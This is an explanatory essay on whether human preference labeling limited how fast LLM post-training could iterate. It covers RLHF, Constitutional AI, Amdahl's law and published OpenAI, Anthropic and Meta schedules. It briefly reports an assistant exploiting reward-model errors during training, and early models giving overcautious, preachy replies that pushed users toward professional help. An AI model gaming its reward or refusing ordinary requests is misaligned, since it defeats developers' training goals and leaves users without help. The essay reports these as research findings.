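# Was human preference labeling ever the binding constraint on how fast post-training could iterate?

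## The post-training cycle and the claim that human labels slow it

Developers build a large language model in two phases, pretraining and post-training. In pretraining, they train a network to predict the next word or word fragment across a very large body of text. The resulting model can continue a passage but does not reliably answer a question. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2026) gives the example of a pretrained Llama model that completes a sentence about the American president in 2006 with the right name, then runs on into unrelated dates and scraps of web text. Post-training is all the training after pretraining, and it turns the text predictor into a usable assistant or agent.

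For several years, a central part of post-training relied on human judgment. Paid workers compared model answers, developers trained the model on those comparisons, and the workers then compared the improved model's answers. From the end of 2022, some developers began using models to make the comparisons, and speed was among the reasons they gave. The change would speed up post-training only if human labeling had been slowing it down. It may have been, but each cycle also takes computing time, engineering, testing and deliberation, and no laboratory seems to have published a full breakdown of how long each part took.

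### One round, step by step

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes an early version of the cycle at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. The team started from a 52-billion-parameter model that already behaved roughly like an assistant. A worker typed a request, the model produced two responses, and the worker picked the more helpful and honest one and continued the conversation from there. Each pick is a preference label, a judgment of which of two or more answers to the same prompt is better. Workers also recorded how strong their preference was, but the team discarded the weakest preferences and treated the rest as either-or choices. A conversation yielded about four comparisons, and the first dataset held 44,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 42,000 from "red teaming", in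 which workers tried to provoke harmful answers.

The team then trained a second model on these labels. Such a reward model takes any prompt and answer and returns a single number, its score. The scores relate to human choices through a formula:

P(a person prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A)))

where r is the score. Equal scores predict an even split, and a lead of one point predicts that people will prefer the higher-scoring answer about 73 per cent of the time. Training adjusts the reward model until its predictions fit the recorded choices as well as they can.

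The next stage is reinforcement learning. The assistant model answers a large number of prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and an algorithm adjusts the assistant to make answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. Bai and colleagues subtracted a penalty from the score, equal to 0.001 times a measure of how far the model's outputs had drifted from those of its starting version. The whole procedure, with a reward model built from human preference labels, is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Nobody labels anything while this stage runs, because people have provided their labels beforehand. A language model had written 369,000 of the prompts, and the other 137,000 came from the existing dataset.

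The team then evaluated the model by running standard benchmarks and asking workers to compare answers from different versions. It converted the win rates into Elo scores, which are also used to rate chess players. It used these results to decide which versions to keep and which to show the workers, and the process began again. A round is one pass of collecting data, training, evaluating and choosing the next checkpoint (a saved version of the model). The cycle time is the calendar time from the start of one round to the start of the next.

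Teams return to human labelers after training a reward model because it learns from the answers of an older, weaker assistant and becomes less trustworthy as the assistant improves. Bai and colleagues tested this by splitting their labels in half, training a reward model on each half, and then training an assistant against one while scoring it with the other. The two scores agreed up to about 150,000 training samples. After that, the reward model used in training gave higher scores than the other, a sign that the assistant had begun to exploit that reward model's errors. The team proposed collecting new comparisons of answers from the newest model. Data made from the answers of the model now in training, or of a close predecessor, is called on-policy data.

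### AI feedback and verifiable rewards

With AI feedback, a model compares the responses instead of a person. An overlapping team at Anthropic introduced the best-known version later the same year in *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022). They first had a model criticise and rewrite its own harmful answers according to written principles, then fine-tuned a model on the rewritten answers. For the reinforcement learning stage, they gave a "feedback model" a conversation, two possible responses marked A and B, and a principle, such as to choose the response that a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely give. They used the probabilities that the feedback model assigned to "A" and "B" as the label. The team wrote 16 such principles and drew one at random for each comparison.

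The remaining steps were ordinary RLHF: train a reward model, then train the assistant against it. AI feedback replaced only some of the human labels. The reward model learned from 182,831 machine-made comparisons about harmlessness and 135,296 human comparisons about helpfulness, so people still supplied about 43 per cent of the labels in the experiment that gave AI feedback its name. The method also depends on a model that can judge responses competently. Lambert says models became dependable enough for this work with the GPT-4 generation, which came after the Anthropic paper.

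A verifiable reward replaces the comparison with an automatic check, such as whether the final answer to a mathematics problem is correct or whether a program passes its tests. The model makes many complete attempts at a task, called rollouts, and training favours whatever led to success. When the task involves tools and several steps, developers call the task, its tools and its scoring method an RL environment. Lambert traces the technique's current name to Tülu 3, an open post-training recipe from the autumn of 2024. Many tasks have no such check, so developers have turned to rubrics, which are lists of criteria for a particular prompt that a model uses to grade each answer. Grading by rubric is still AI feedback, though the criteria can be nearly as definite as a test.

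Both routes still require human work to produce the training signal. Somebody has to write the principles, build the environment or inspect the rubric. Instead of labeling thousands of pairs, people do a smaller number of design tasks, which may be quick or slow.

### Where the time in a round can go

Five uses of time compete for the length of a round: label wait, compute, engineering, evaluation and decisions.

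Label wait is the part of the cycle time in which work that needs new human labels is stalled because they have not arrived. It can be shorter than the time labeling takes. Bai and colleagues ran most of their experiments on labels they already had while workers produced the next set, so those experiments had no label wait, however long the workers took. If the team had stopped work until the new labels arrived, every day of collection would have counted as label wait.

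Compute time is the hours machines spend generating answers, training models and running tests. Engineering time goes into building and repairing everything around them, and engineering problems can hold up labels that arrived on time. Lambert warns that human data often goes stale when a team cannot readily fit it into its training pipeline. Decisions take time because people can seldom make them from test scores alone. The developers of Olmo 3, an open model, chose a final checkpoint with better mathematics, coding and reasoning scores over others that did best on chat benchmarks. They had to judge which mattered more, since they could not have measured it.

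Evaluation needs care, partly because its results are noisy. Lambert cites figures from the Olmo 3 project in which repeated runs of the same model on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, vary with a standard deviation of about 1.5 points, compared with 0.2 on the broader MMLU test. A team therefore needs repeated runs before it can act on a one-point gain on GPQA. Evaluation may also need people. In *Constitutional AI*, workers made more than 18,000 comparisons to rank 24 saved versions of the models. Those comparisons are human preference labels used for evaluation, and a team that delays its next step until they arrive is in label wait, even if a machine produced every label in its training data. Bai and colleagues called this kind of human test "slow and expensive" in their earlier paper, which is why they used the split-half experiment alongside it.

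A binding constraint is a step or resource that, if relaxed, would shorten the cycle with everything else unchanged. A step can take a long time without being one. If labels take two weeks and the engineers need the same two weeks to repair the training code, getting the labels instantly would save no time. Whether a step limits the cycle depends on the critical path, the sequence of steps that must follow one another.

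### The claim and its qualifier

*Constitutional AI* lists four motivations. The first three are to use AI systems to help supervise other AI systems, to train an assistant that is harmless without being evasive, and to make the principles behind its behaviour more transparent. The fourth is to reduce iteration time, because developers would no longer need to collect new human labels "when altering the objective". The introduction develops the first three under separate headings, but it gives the fourth only a single clause and doesn't estimate how much time collecting new labels took.

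Changing the objective, meaning what counts as a good answer, is the awkward case, as the paper's own history shows. In the earlier project, red-teaming workers picked the more harmful of two responses at each turn so that the team could explore how badly the model might behave. The resulting labels contained little about what a good reply to a dangerous request would look like, and a flat refusal earned a high score. At one stage the models recommended professional help to users who expressed any displeasure at all. By December 2022 the team wanted an assistant that would engage with such requests and explain its objections. The old labels worked against this goal because they rewarded the behaviour the team was trying to remove. Bai and colleagues suspect that the labels also rewarded this behaviour in the paper's human-feedback model, which was still trained on them.

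With human labels, developers can fix such a problem by writing new instructions and collecting labels again, and the earlier paper describes a plan to do this. With AI feedback, they can edit the principles instead. When the new models were preachy and accusatory, Bai and colleagues reworded some principles to discourage over-reaction and found that behaviour seemed to improve, though this was an impression and not a measurement. After such an edit, the feedback model must still label the pairs again, and the team must train a new reward model, repeat the reinforcement learning and examine the results.

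When a team repeats a round with the same objective, its old comparisons remain valid. Bai and colleagues mixed new comparisons in with the old ones. A team that wants to try another learning rate or a larger reward model can therefore start at once. It may still want on-policy labels, for the reasons already given, but it can go ahead with the labels it has and accept a somewhat less reliable reward model. A team that has changed its mind about what a good answer is can't do this unless a model can do the judging. The claim in *Constitutional AI* is thus much narrower than the claim that human labels slow post-training in general, and it could be true even if the general claim is false.

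### What an iteration is, and how labels can limit one

"Iteration" can mean an experiment, a training round or a public release. An experiment is a single trial of a change in data, method or settings, and many experiments reuse existing data. According to Lambert, the Tülu 3 team ran on the order of thousands of experiments and evaluations on a small model before arriving at the final version. A round is the full pass described above. A public release is a version that users can obtain, and it may follow many rounds or few. For the second release of its small OLMoE assistant, the Allen Institute for AI changed only the post-training, and the average benchmark score rose from 35 to 48.

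Saving time at one of these levels does not necessarily shorten the next. A researcher may be able to test a new principle this afternoon instead of next month, while the release date still depends on a safety review or on the product around the model. The sentence in *Constitutional AI* is best read as a claim about experiments and rounds, not releases.

Besides causing delay, labels can limit a project through their price, their quality and the skills they cover. Lambert estimates that a single human preference label costs a dollar or more in 2026, and sometimes above ten dollars per prompt, while a judgment from a strong model costs less than a cent. A group without the budget has to go without human labels. Anthropic's researchers agreed with their own workers on only about 63 per cent of a sample of comparisons, and faster delivery would not have raised that figure. Lambert's rule of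 thumb is that human labels are noisy but have little systematic bias, while AI labels have little noise but more systematic bias. The Anthropic workers also often preferred responses containing broken web links, because the team did not expect them to check facts much. Collecting more such labels would not produce a good training signal for factual accuracy.

Of time, cost, quality and coverage, only time limits speed directly. The other three can cause delays, e.g., when a team has to discard a bad batch and order another, but a laboratory may have excellent reasons to abandon human labels for any of those three without ever having waited for them. The switch to AI feedback is therefore, on its own, weak evidence that labeling had limited how fast post-training could iterate.

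That leaves three possible answers. Human labeling may have been the binding constraint generally, and replacing it shortened the cycle wherever developers had relied on it. It may have been binding only for some changes or periods, such as when a team rewrote its objective, or in the years before models could judge answers reliably. Or it may never have been binding, because compute, engineering, evaluation or decisions would have taken as long anyway, in which case AI feedback made post-training cheaper or broader but not faster.

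## How much removing one delay can shorten a cycle

A team that knows what share of its cycle it spends waiting for labels can work out the most time that faster labels could save. The rule for this is Amdahl's law, which takes its name from the computer architect Gene Amdahl. Amdahl (1967), in *Validity of the Single Processor Approach to Achieving Large Scale Computing Capabilities*, argued for making single processors faster instead of running many side by side, because some of a program's work has to happen in sequence and extra processors do nothing for that part. The argument is now usually written as a formula:

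S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

S is the speed-up of the whole process, which is its old duration divided by its new one. The improved part took up a share p of the old duration and now runs s times as fast. If the whole process used to take one unit of time, the improved part took p and now takes p/s, while the rest still takes 1 − p.

As s grows, p/s shrinks towards zero and S approaches a ceiling of 1/(1 − p). If label wait is a tenth of the cycle (p = 0.1), instant labels can make the cycle at most 1.11 times as fast. At a fifth the ceiling is 1.25, and at a half it is 2. With p = 0.2, an AI judge that returns labels ten times as fast already gives a speed-up of 1.22, so making it faster still would gain little.

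The formula can also help check a claimed speed-up when nobody has published a breakdown of the cycle time. If faster labels alone made rounds S times as fast, then p was at least 1 − 1/S. For example, if a developer reports that replacing human labels made its rounds three times as fast, and nothing else changed, then the team must have been waiting for labels at least two-thirds of the time.

### When steps overlap

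The hard part is choosing p. In an invented example, human labels take 7 days to arrive, and engineers spend the first 4 of those days repairing the training code. Training, which needs both the labels and the code, then takes 3 days, evaluation takes 4, and decisions take 2, so the cycle is 7 + 3 + 4 + 2 = 16 days.

Labeling takes 7 of the 16 days. With instant labels, the cycle would still take 4 + 3 + 4 + 2 = 13 days, a speed-up of 1.23, because the engineering done alongside labeling takes 4 days. Putting p = 7/16 into the formula gives a higher ceiling of 1.78, or a cycle of 9 days, because the formula doesn't account for that overlap. Cutting labeling from 7 days to 4 saves the full 3 days, and cutting it further saves nothing because training would still have to wait for the engineering.

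Amdahl's law still holds here if p is based on the label wait, not the time labeling takes. The team could not have started training until the fourth day even with the labels in hand, so the label wait is 3 days, and p = 3/16 gives the correct speedup of 1.23. A labeling company that delivered in 4 days would therefore have helped this team as much as a model that delivered at once.

Project managers call the time that a step adds to the whole its "drag". The example looks like this when the team removes one step and leaves the others alone:

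| Step | Days it takes | Days saved by removing it | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human labeling | 7 | 3 | 1.23 |
| Engineering | 4 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Training | 3 | 3 | 1.23 |
| Evaluation | 4 | 4 | 1.33 |
| Decisions | 2 | 2 | 1.14 |

Labeling takes the longest, but evaluation adds more time to the cycle. Engineering adds none, since it could run 3 days late without delaying other work. Removing both labeling and engineering, however, would save 7 days, more than the combined savings from removing each alone, and would shorten the cycle to the 9 days estimated from the simple share.

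A count of labeling days can also be too low if it leaves out human labeling done during evaluation. Suppose the team spends 2 of its 4 evaluation days waiting for workers to compare versions of the model. If a model could replace people in both labeling and evaluation, the cycle would shorten to 11 days, a speed-up of 1.45 times.

### What puts labels on the critical path

Labeling is on the critical path when it must use the newest model's answers. It cannot start before that model exists, and the next training run cannot start until the labels arrive. The example also assumed that labeling begins only after the team has finished its decisions, but a team can often start labeling earlier.

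A team can avoid waiting for labels by collecting them while other work goes on. Workers can compare the previous model's answers while the current one trains, which leaves plenty of time but produces labels that are one model out of date. Or they can start on the new model's answers on the day its training ends (day 0). Evaluation then runs to day 4, decisions to day 6 and engineering to day 10, and the next training run ends on day 13. The labels arrive on day 7, 3 days before that training run starts. The team never waits for labels, so its cycle takes 13 days, the same as it would with instant labels. The drawback is that the workers spend 6 days on a checkpoint the team may then reject.

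Under this arrangement, labeling limits the cycle only if it takes longer than evaluation, decisions and engineering, which together take 10 days here. If labels took 14 days, the cycle would be 14 + 3 = 17 days, and instant labels would again speed it up, by a factor of 1.31. So the same 7 days of labeling can add 3 days to the cycle or none, depending on when the workers are allowed to start.

A team whose objective has not changed can also reuse old labels, which removes the wait for new ones but makes the reward model less reliable. How often the team has to wait for new labels then depends on how many rounds it can run before the lower reliability matters, which has to be measured.

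Finally, a team can run several versions in parallel, so that engineers and machines work on one version while another waits for labels. This doesn't shorten the wait, so whether it helps depends on what the team is trying to speed up.

### Delay and throughput

Delay is the time between requesting a set of labels and receiving it, while throughput is the number of labels that arrive in a week. Meta, for example, collected labels for its Llama 2 chat models in weekly batches. We can infer something about throughput from that, but we can't tell from it alone whether anyone was waiting for labels.

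Low labeling throughput can cause delay. A team that needs 40,000 comparisons from a supplier who delivers 10,000 a week has to wait four weeks or train on fewer. Hiring more workers helps, up to a point. Suppose that, of the 7 days in the example, 3 are spent writing instructions, training workers and checking their first results, and 4 are spent labeling. Amdahl's law applies within the labeling step too, so doubling the number of workers would cut the total to 5 days, and no number of workers would cut it below 3.

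Running versions in parallel increases throughput but doesn't shorten the delay. If the example team ran two versions 8 days apart, it would finish a round every 8 days, provided it had the people and machines for both, but each round would still take 16 days. Two overlapping rounds are worth less than two in succession, because the second starts before the team has learned anything from the first. Economists who model research call the losses from parallel work "stepping on toes". *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) represents them with a parameter, λ, which is below 1 when parallel efforts duplicate each other, so that twice the research gives less than twice the rate of progress. Both versions also draw on the same supply of labels, so if labelers are scarce, each version gets half as many labels.

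AI feedback can give a team far more labels per week even in a round where it saves no time. In computing, John Gustafson pointed out in 1988 that people with more processors tend to take on larger problems instead of finishing the old ones sooner, and he proposed measuring speed-up on the larger problem. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026), a model of how people work with AI agents, replaces 1 − p in Amdahl's formula with the share of work that is novel and needs human judgment. It treats Gustafson's law as the counterpoint, since agents let people get through more routine problems in the same time.

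A post-training team could likewise keep its 16-day cycle and use cheap labels to test five sets of principles in each round instead of one. It would gain a good deal, but its cycle time would not show it. An unchanged schedule after a switch to AI feedback is therefore poor evidence that labels had never caused a delay, since the team may have used the time it saved to run a bigger round.

### The dispute over Amdahl's law in AI research

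People disagree about whether the law's ceiling applies to AI research, mostly when discussing forecasts of automated research. The software engineer Steve Newman responded to one such forecast, AI 2027, in *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* (2025). The forecast has AI systems eventually speeding up AI research by a factor of 2,000. Newman argued that research consists of many activities, such as cleaning data, designing evaluations, managing training runs and testing for safety, and that some will be harder to automate than others. Very large speed-ups would need nearly all of them to get faster. A commenter on the post calculated that if 10 activities out of 200 get no faster, and each is at least 0.1 per cent of the work, the whole can speed up at most 100 times. Newman added that in practice the law often begins to matter at factors as small as 2, and any saving from faster labels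 is likely to fall in that range.

AI 2027 had anticipated the objection. It imagined a company where researchers spend half their time carrying out experiments, and an AI system that is very good at choosing experiments but no help in carrying them out. It argued that much better choices of experiments could more than double progress, even though half the work went no faster. Newman thought this treated progress as a simple product of two factors, when it depends on many activities and a team cannot make up for every slow one. He also expected skill at choosing experiments to come late.

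Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied that the forecast defines its "superhuman AI researcher" as better than people at whatever task would otherwise be the bottleneck, so no slow human step remains. Limits on compute might still hold research back, but that would be a separate argument. Newman accepted that his use of Amdahl's law had rested mainly on a misunderstanding of these definitions. His original argument still applies to AI feedback, though, because replacing human labelers speeds up one step and leaves people in charge of the others.

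The more relevant reply is that Amdahl's formula keeps the amount of each kind of work fixed, while a team can substitute one kind for another. Once a step becomes fast, the team may do more of it and less of something slow, or move people to whichever step is now the bottleneck. It may also find that some of the slow work was worth doing only because there was time for it.

Economists measure how far one input can replace another with the elasticity of substitution, σ. Kwa (2026), a researcher at the evaluation organisation METR, uses it to estimate how much coding agents have increased the output of Anthropic's researchers. With p and s as before, and with people dividing their time as well as possible, his formula for the gain is:

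U = (p·s^(σ−1) + 1 − p)^(1/(σ−1))

At σ = 0, neither input can replace the other, and the formula becomes Amdahl's law. As σ approaches 1, the gain approaches s^p, which has no upper limit. If researchers used to spend half their time coding, as Kwa assumes, even infinitely fast coding could at most double their output at σ = 0. At σ = 1, the eightfold rise in code that Anthropic reported implies a 2.83-fold gain in output.

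Kwa argues that σ is probably at least 0.5. With less substitution, researchers would have moved most of their time away from coding, and Anthropic could have produced eight times as much code only if each hour of coding had become more than 23 times as productive. This is some evidence that Amdahl's ceiling is too strict for a researcher's day. But the argument relies on counting lines of code, and Kwa finds that if AI-written code is about 1.8 times as wordy, the gain is roughly 2 in one version of his model. He gives the conclusion as his own opinion and notes that others at METR disagree.

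In the example, labels take 3 of the 16 days, so p is 3/16. If labels became ten times as fast, the formula would give 1.20 with no substitution, 1.32 with σ = 0.5 and 1.54 with σ = 1. These are gains in the value of the work done, and only the figure for no substitution can be read as a change in cycle time. Nobody knows σ for labels and the rest of post-training. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* assumes a value between 0 and 1 for research tasks in general. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) estimated the elasticity of substitution between compute and research labor from data on four AI companies between 2014 and 2024. They concluded that compute may remain a bottleneck if progress depends on experiments at the largest scale. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) reports almost no usable evidence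 on how strongly research effort responds to better AI, and suggests that future models should explain which tasks laboratories choose to automate.

### Both arguments applied to the example

On Newman's original reasoning, better labeling can shorten the example team's cycle to 13 days at most. To double its old pace, the team would need an 8-day cycle, so it would have to cut the other 5 days from engineering, training, evaluation and decisions. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) describes something similar at the company. It cites Amdahl's law to explain why human code review became a new bottleneck once Claude was writing most of the company's code, and adds that employees now produce far more ideas and tools than the company can pursue.

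In the substitution reply, the team changes its habits. While labels took a week, the engineers had 3 spare days and no reason to hurry. Now every day of engineering lengthens the cycle, so they postpone a day of repairs until training is running. The team also uses the AI judge for the first sorting of checkpoints, which cuts evaluation from 4 days to 2. The new cycle is 3 + 3 + 2 + 2 = 10 days, a speed-up of 1.6 times.

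That is well above 1.23, but some of it has little to do with the training labels. The team could have shortened the cycle to 14 days by using an AI judge for evaluation while still training on human labels. Putting off the repairs, however, would have saved nothing while the labels took a week. A fair test therefore compares the reorganized team's 14-day cycle with human labels to its 10-day cycle without them, which gives a speed-up of 1.4 from removing the labels. This supports the substitution reply's claim that simply applying the formula can underestimate the benefit, though comparing the team's schedule before and after would overestimate it.

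Teams can also reorganize around a slow step, and they have had good reason to. If the 10-day team went back to human labels but had its workers start labeling on the day training ended, evaluation would finish on day 2, decisions on day 4 and engineering on day 7. The labels would also arrive on day 7, so the cycle would still take 10 days and AI feedback would save this team no time.

The team would have no slack left, however. If coding agents cut another day from engineering, the team would have to wait a day for its labels. Human labeling may thus have started to delay a team after a few years even though the labelers worked as fast as before.

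## Published schedules of training with human preference labels

Between 2019 and 2024, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta published papers on training with human preference labels that give partial records of their schedules, in some mixture of label counts, computing totals and calendar intervals. They usually report labeling as a number of comparisons or worker-hours and training as an amount of computation, so converting either into days means guessing how many people and chips were at work.

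### OpenAI's early experiments

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, built label wait into the training program itself. They were training GPT-2, a model with 774 million parameters, to continue stories in a given style and to summarize news articles and Reddit posts. Workers for Scale AI, a data-labeling company, picked the best of four outputs. In the main summarization runs they did this while reinforcement learning was under way, so that the reward model could keep up with the changing model. A run consisted of 2 million attempts, and before each one the program compared the number of labels received with a target and paused if it had too few. The target at attempt n was:

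L(n) = L₀ + (L − L₀)(1 − (1 − n/2,000,000)²)

where L₀ is the number of labels needed at the start and L the number needed by the end. The curve is steepest at the beginning. A quarter of the way through, the program already needed 44 per cent of the labels that workers would supply during training, and halfway through it needed 75 per cent. It also kept at least 1,000 requests open so that the workers would not run out.

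Any pause under this rule was time spent waiting for labels. Ziegler and colleagues don't report how long the pauses lasted, but they do describe problems with getting labels quickly. Scale AI had to change its usual quality checks, and by the time it identified a careless worker, the reward model might already have learned from that person's answers. The researchers also missed that some labelers seemed to be checking summaries mainly for copied text, which is quick to do, and the trained models copied whole sentences. Label collection, reward modeling and reinforcement learning ran as one system, so a bug in any of them broke the whole run, and the researchers found it hard to work on one part at a time.

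Their remedy was to collect labels more slowly. They planned to collect a batch, train the reward model on it, run reinforcement learning with the reward model fixed, and only then collect the next batch. They noted that each batch could take far longer to arrive, which would make quality control easier. A team that thought label delay was holding it back would probably not have accepted a longer wait. The researchers believed that data quality was the limiting factor and that rushing to get labels had lowered it. But they were testing a method, and a team with a release date might have minded the wait more.

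In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained models of up to 6.7 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts. They alternated between sending labelers a large batch of comparisons and retraining on everything collected so far. Reinforcement learning for the largest model took about 320 GPU-days. The labels took "thousands of labeler hours" and a good deal of researchers' time to keep label quality high.

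Both figures measure total effort, so the calendar time depends on how many chips or people share the work. The training would take 10 days on 32 chips and two and a half days on 128. Twenty-one labelers answered a voluntary survey about their backgrounds. If 21 people worked 40-hour weeks, 2,000 hours of labeling would take them a little over two weeks, and 8,000 hours would take more than nine. Labeling the whole dataset therefore probably took longer than the final training run, although the team spread the labeling over several rounds.

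Those rounds varied widely in size. The comparisons listed in the paper for the four generations of reward model total about 10,800, 41,900, 47,100 and 64,700. The team trained one new generation after adding 31,000 comparisons and another after adding only 5,200, so no fixed quota of labels set the pace. Stiennon and colleagues say that they had no systematic plan for which models' summaries to send out and chose what seemed best at the time. They also improved the data cleaning and the training settings between generations, so the timing of a round may have depended on the researchers' ideas as well as on the workers.

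Labels were still scarce. The team usually bought one label per comparison to get as many comparisons as possible, even though a majority vote of three labelers raised agreement with the researchers from 72 to 77 per cent. It also dropped a planned baseline, a model trained on an equal amount of human-written summaries, because writing them would have cost too much. These limits on throughput and money made the experiments noisier and fewer, whether or not anyone had to wait for a batch of labels.

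### InstructGPT

OpenAI then applied the method to general requests. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes InstructGPT, a set of GPT-3 models with up to 175 billion parameters that about 40 contractors helped to train. The contractors demonstrated good answers to about 13,000 prompts and ranked model answers to about 33,000. The reinforcement learning stage used another 31,000 prompts and no new labels.

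The contractors ranked between four and nine answers at a time, according to the paper "to speed up comparison collection". A ranking of K answers yields K(K − 1)/2 pairs, which is 6 for four answers and 36 for nine, so the 33,000 prompts would have produced between 198,000 and 1.2 million pairs. Pairs from the same ranking overlap heavily, so the gain is smaller than these counts suggest. When the researchers shuffled all the pairs together as if they were independent, the reward model overfitted after a single pass through the data.

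Ouyang and colleagues measure computing in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is the work a machine does in a day at a thousand trillion operations per second. Supervised training of the largest model on the demonstrations took 4.9 petaflop/s-days and reinforcement learning took 60, compared with 3,640 for pretraining GPT-3. A cluster able to pretrain GPT-3 in 30 days could in principle do the supervised training in about an hour and the reinforcement learning in about 12.

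Split evenly among forty contractors, 33,000 prompts would have given each person 825 sets of answers to rank. At one minute per set, which seems impossibly fast for up to nine answers, each person would have needed almost 14 hours, or nearly two working days. At ten minutes per set, the work would have taken about three and a half weeks full-time. The labeling very likely took longer than the final run, even though reinforcement learning uses chips less efficiently than pretraining, because the model has to generate text during training, and a smaller cluster would take longer. The 60 units exclude failed and exploratory runs, which the paper doesn't count separately.

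That comparison matters less because the team seems to have repeated the cycle of labeling and training only a few times. It could have collected new rankings on each improved model, but most of the comparisons were of answers from the supervised models, which existed before reinforcement learning began. Most of the ranking could therefore have delayed the project only once, at the beginning, rather than in every round. The team could also have shortened the collection by hiring more people, but it kept the group small so that researchers could talk to the contractors and settle difficult cases, again putting quality ahead of speed.

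How long a label takes also depends on the task. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021), OpenAI built book summaries from summaries of short passages. Labelers needed more than 12 hours on average to read a full book and more than another hour to summarize it, over 50 times as long as one of the short tasks took. However many people a team hires, it can't get the first judgment on a whole book in much less than two working days. The labor that produced 100,000 short demonstrations and comparisons would have covered at most 2,000 books. OpenAI split the task up partly to get around this. Label times from chat or short summaries are therefore a poor guide to work that takes a person all day to check.

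### Weekly updates at Anthropic

None of the OpenAI papers gives the length of a round, but the 2022 paper on Anthropic's helpful and harmless assistant gives an approximate one. In the last phase of the project, Bai and colleagues updated their reward models and assistants about once a week for about five weeks, using fresh labels each time. Workers produced 22,000 comparisons of helpfulness over that period, or about 4,400 a week. The team already had 44,000 comparisons from its starting model and 52,000 from a stage in which a reward model had picked the best of several candidate answers, so a week's new labels added only about 4 per cent to the pool.

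If a round took a week, the team waited at most a week for labels, and less if training and testing didn't overlap with labeling. This doesn't show that labeling determined the schedule. Labels arrived continuously rather than in a single delivery, and the researchers decided when they had enough. They could have updated twice a week with about 2,200 new comparisons each time, provided the rest of the work could keep up. A weekly schedule is also convenient for people who plan their work by the week. The researchers also ran a controlled test of whether fresh labels helped at all.

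At 4,400 comparisons a week, replacing the 42,000 in the first red-teaming dataset after a change of objective would have taken more than nine weeks. This is only an illustration, because red-teaming is a different task and the team could have hired more workers or used a smaller dataset. But it shows how collecting labels could have caused a minor delay in Anthropic's routine rounds and a serious one when the team changed its objective, which is the case *Constitutional AI* singled out.

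### Reconstructing the Llama 2 schedule

The fullest record is in *LLAMA 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023), which describes how Meta made an open chat model in sizes of up to 70 billion parameters. Workers wrote a prompt, compared answers from two variants of the model and recorded how strongly they preferred one. Their labels arrived in 14 weekly batches totaling 1,418,091 comparisons. The batches grew from 5,561 comparisons in the first to 249,356 in the last, and the final four contained more than half of all comparisons. The team used these labels to train five successive versions of the chat model, RLHF-V1 to RLHF-V5.

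Up to the fourth version, the team relied on rejection sampling. The model wrote several answers to each prompt, a reward model picked the best, and the team fine-tuned the model on the winners. After that it added proximal policy optimization (PPO), the standard reinforcement learning algorithm for this purpose at the time. A PPO run took between 200 and 400 steps, and each step took about 330 seconds on the 70-billion-parameter model:

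- 200 × 330 seconds = 66,000 seconds, or about 18 hours
- 400 × 330 seconds = 132,000 seconds, or about 37 hours

A weekly batch of labels therefore took 4.5 to 9 times as long as a PPO run. This is the clearest case in these papers of labeling taking longer than a stage of training, but PPO was only part of the computation. Touvron and colleagues don't report how long it took to do rejection sampling, train the separate helpfulness and safety reward models, or run the several variants they tried in each round.

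PPO's speed also depended partly on engineering. The team had split the model across machines in a way that worked well for training but made generating text about 20 times slower. It fixed this by gathering the model's weights on each machine before generation and clearing them out afterwards. If generation took half of each 330-second step after the fix, then without it a step would have taken almost an hour and a full run between 8 and 16 days, longer than the wait for a weekly batch of labels.

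Fourteen batches for five versions is nearly three batches per version. If the batches came in consecutive weeks and the versions were evenly spaced, a new version appeared about every 19.6 days. The time that the team spent waiting for labels during those days could have been almost anything:

| What each version had to wait for | Label wait | Largest speed-up from instant labels |
|---|---|---|
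| Nothing, because other work took as long | 0 days | 1.0 |
| One weekly batch | 7 days | 1.6 |
| Two weekly batches | 14 days | 3.5 |
| Labels for all but a 37-hour training run | 18 days | 13 |

The last row marks the limit, since it leaves no time for testing or anything else. The choice among the other rows depends on why the team used several batches per version. It may have needed them. Touvron and colleagues found that reward models kept improving as labels accumulated, with no sign of levelling off, and they expected improvements in the reward model to carry over to the chat model. They also held that the team should collect on-policy labels from the latest version before tuning the next. On this reading, a version had to wait for at least one batch, and waiting for two or three made it better.

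Alternatively, something else may have taken about three weeks while the labels accumulated. The third version had become worse at rhyming poetry, and the team traced this kind of regression to training each version only on answers from the one before. It then began including the best answers from all earlier versions. After the third version, it also added a technique to stop the model from forgetting instructions over a long conversation. Either change could have occupied a team for weeks, and faster labels would not have made the poetry problem easier to diagnose. Touvron and colleagues don't say which explanation is right, and the published numbers fit both.

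### How Meta avoided waiting

To reduce its wait for labels, the Llama 2 team trained its early reward models on public datasets while its first labels were being made. These datasets eventually supplied about 1.5 million comparisons. The comparisons were of other models' answers, so they weren't on-policy, but they let the first round start before any new labels were delivered, when a new project would normally have nothing to train on. The team found no harm in keeping the public data and left it in the training mix.

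The team also collected labels while it worked on the model, which can take labeling off the critical path, as the overlap example showed. After collecting 27,540 written demonstrations, it noticed that the model's own answers were often as good as those people wrote, so it stopped commissioning demonstrations and shifted more of its workers' effort to comparisons.

The researchers mention speed explicitly in connection with evaluation. To choose among the variants in each round, they first looked at scores from their latest reward models, in order to save money and "increase iteration speed", and kept human evaluation for major versions. The final human tests of helpfulness used about 4,000 prompts with three raters for each answer. Repeating tests on that scale for every variant would have taken a lot of labor, and the team evidently expected it to be slow. This is good evidence that human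 judgment would have delayed the work if the team had used it for every choice. But these judgments were for evaluation, and the substitute was an ordinary reward model trained on human labels, so a team could get this gain in speed without AI feedback.

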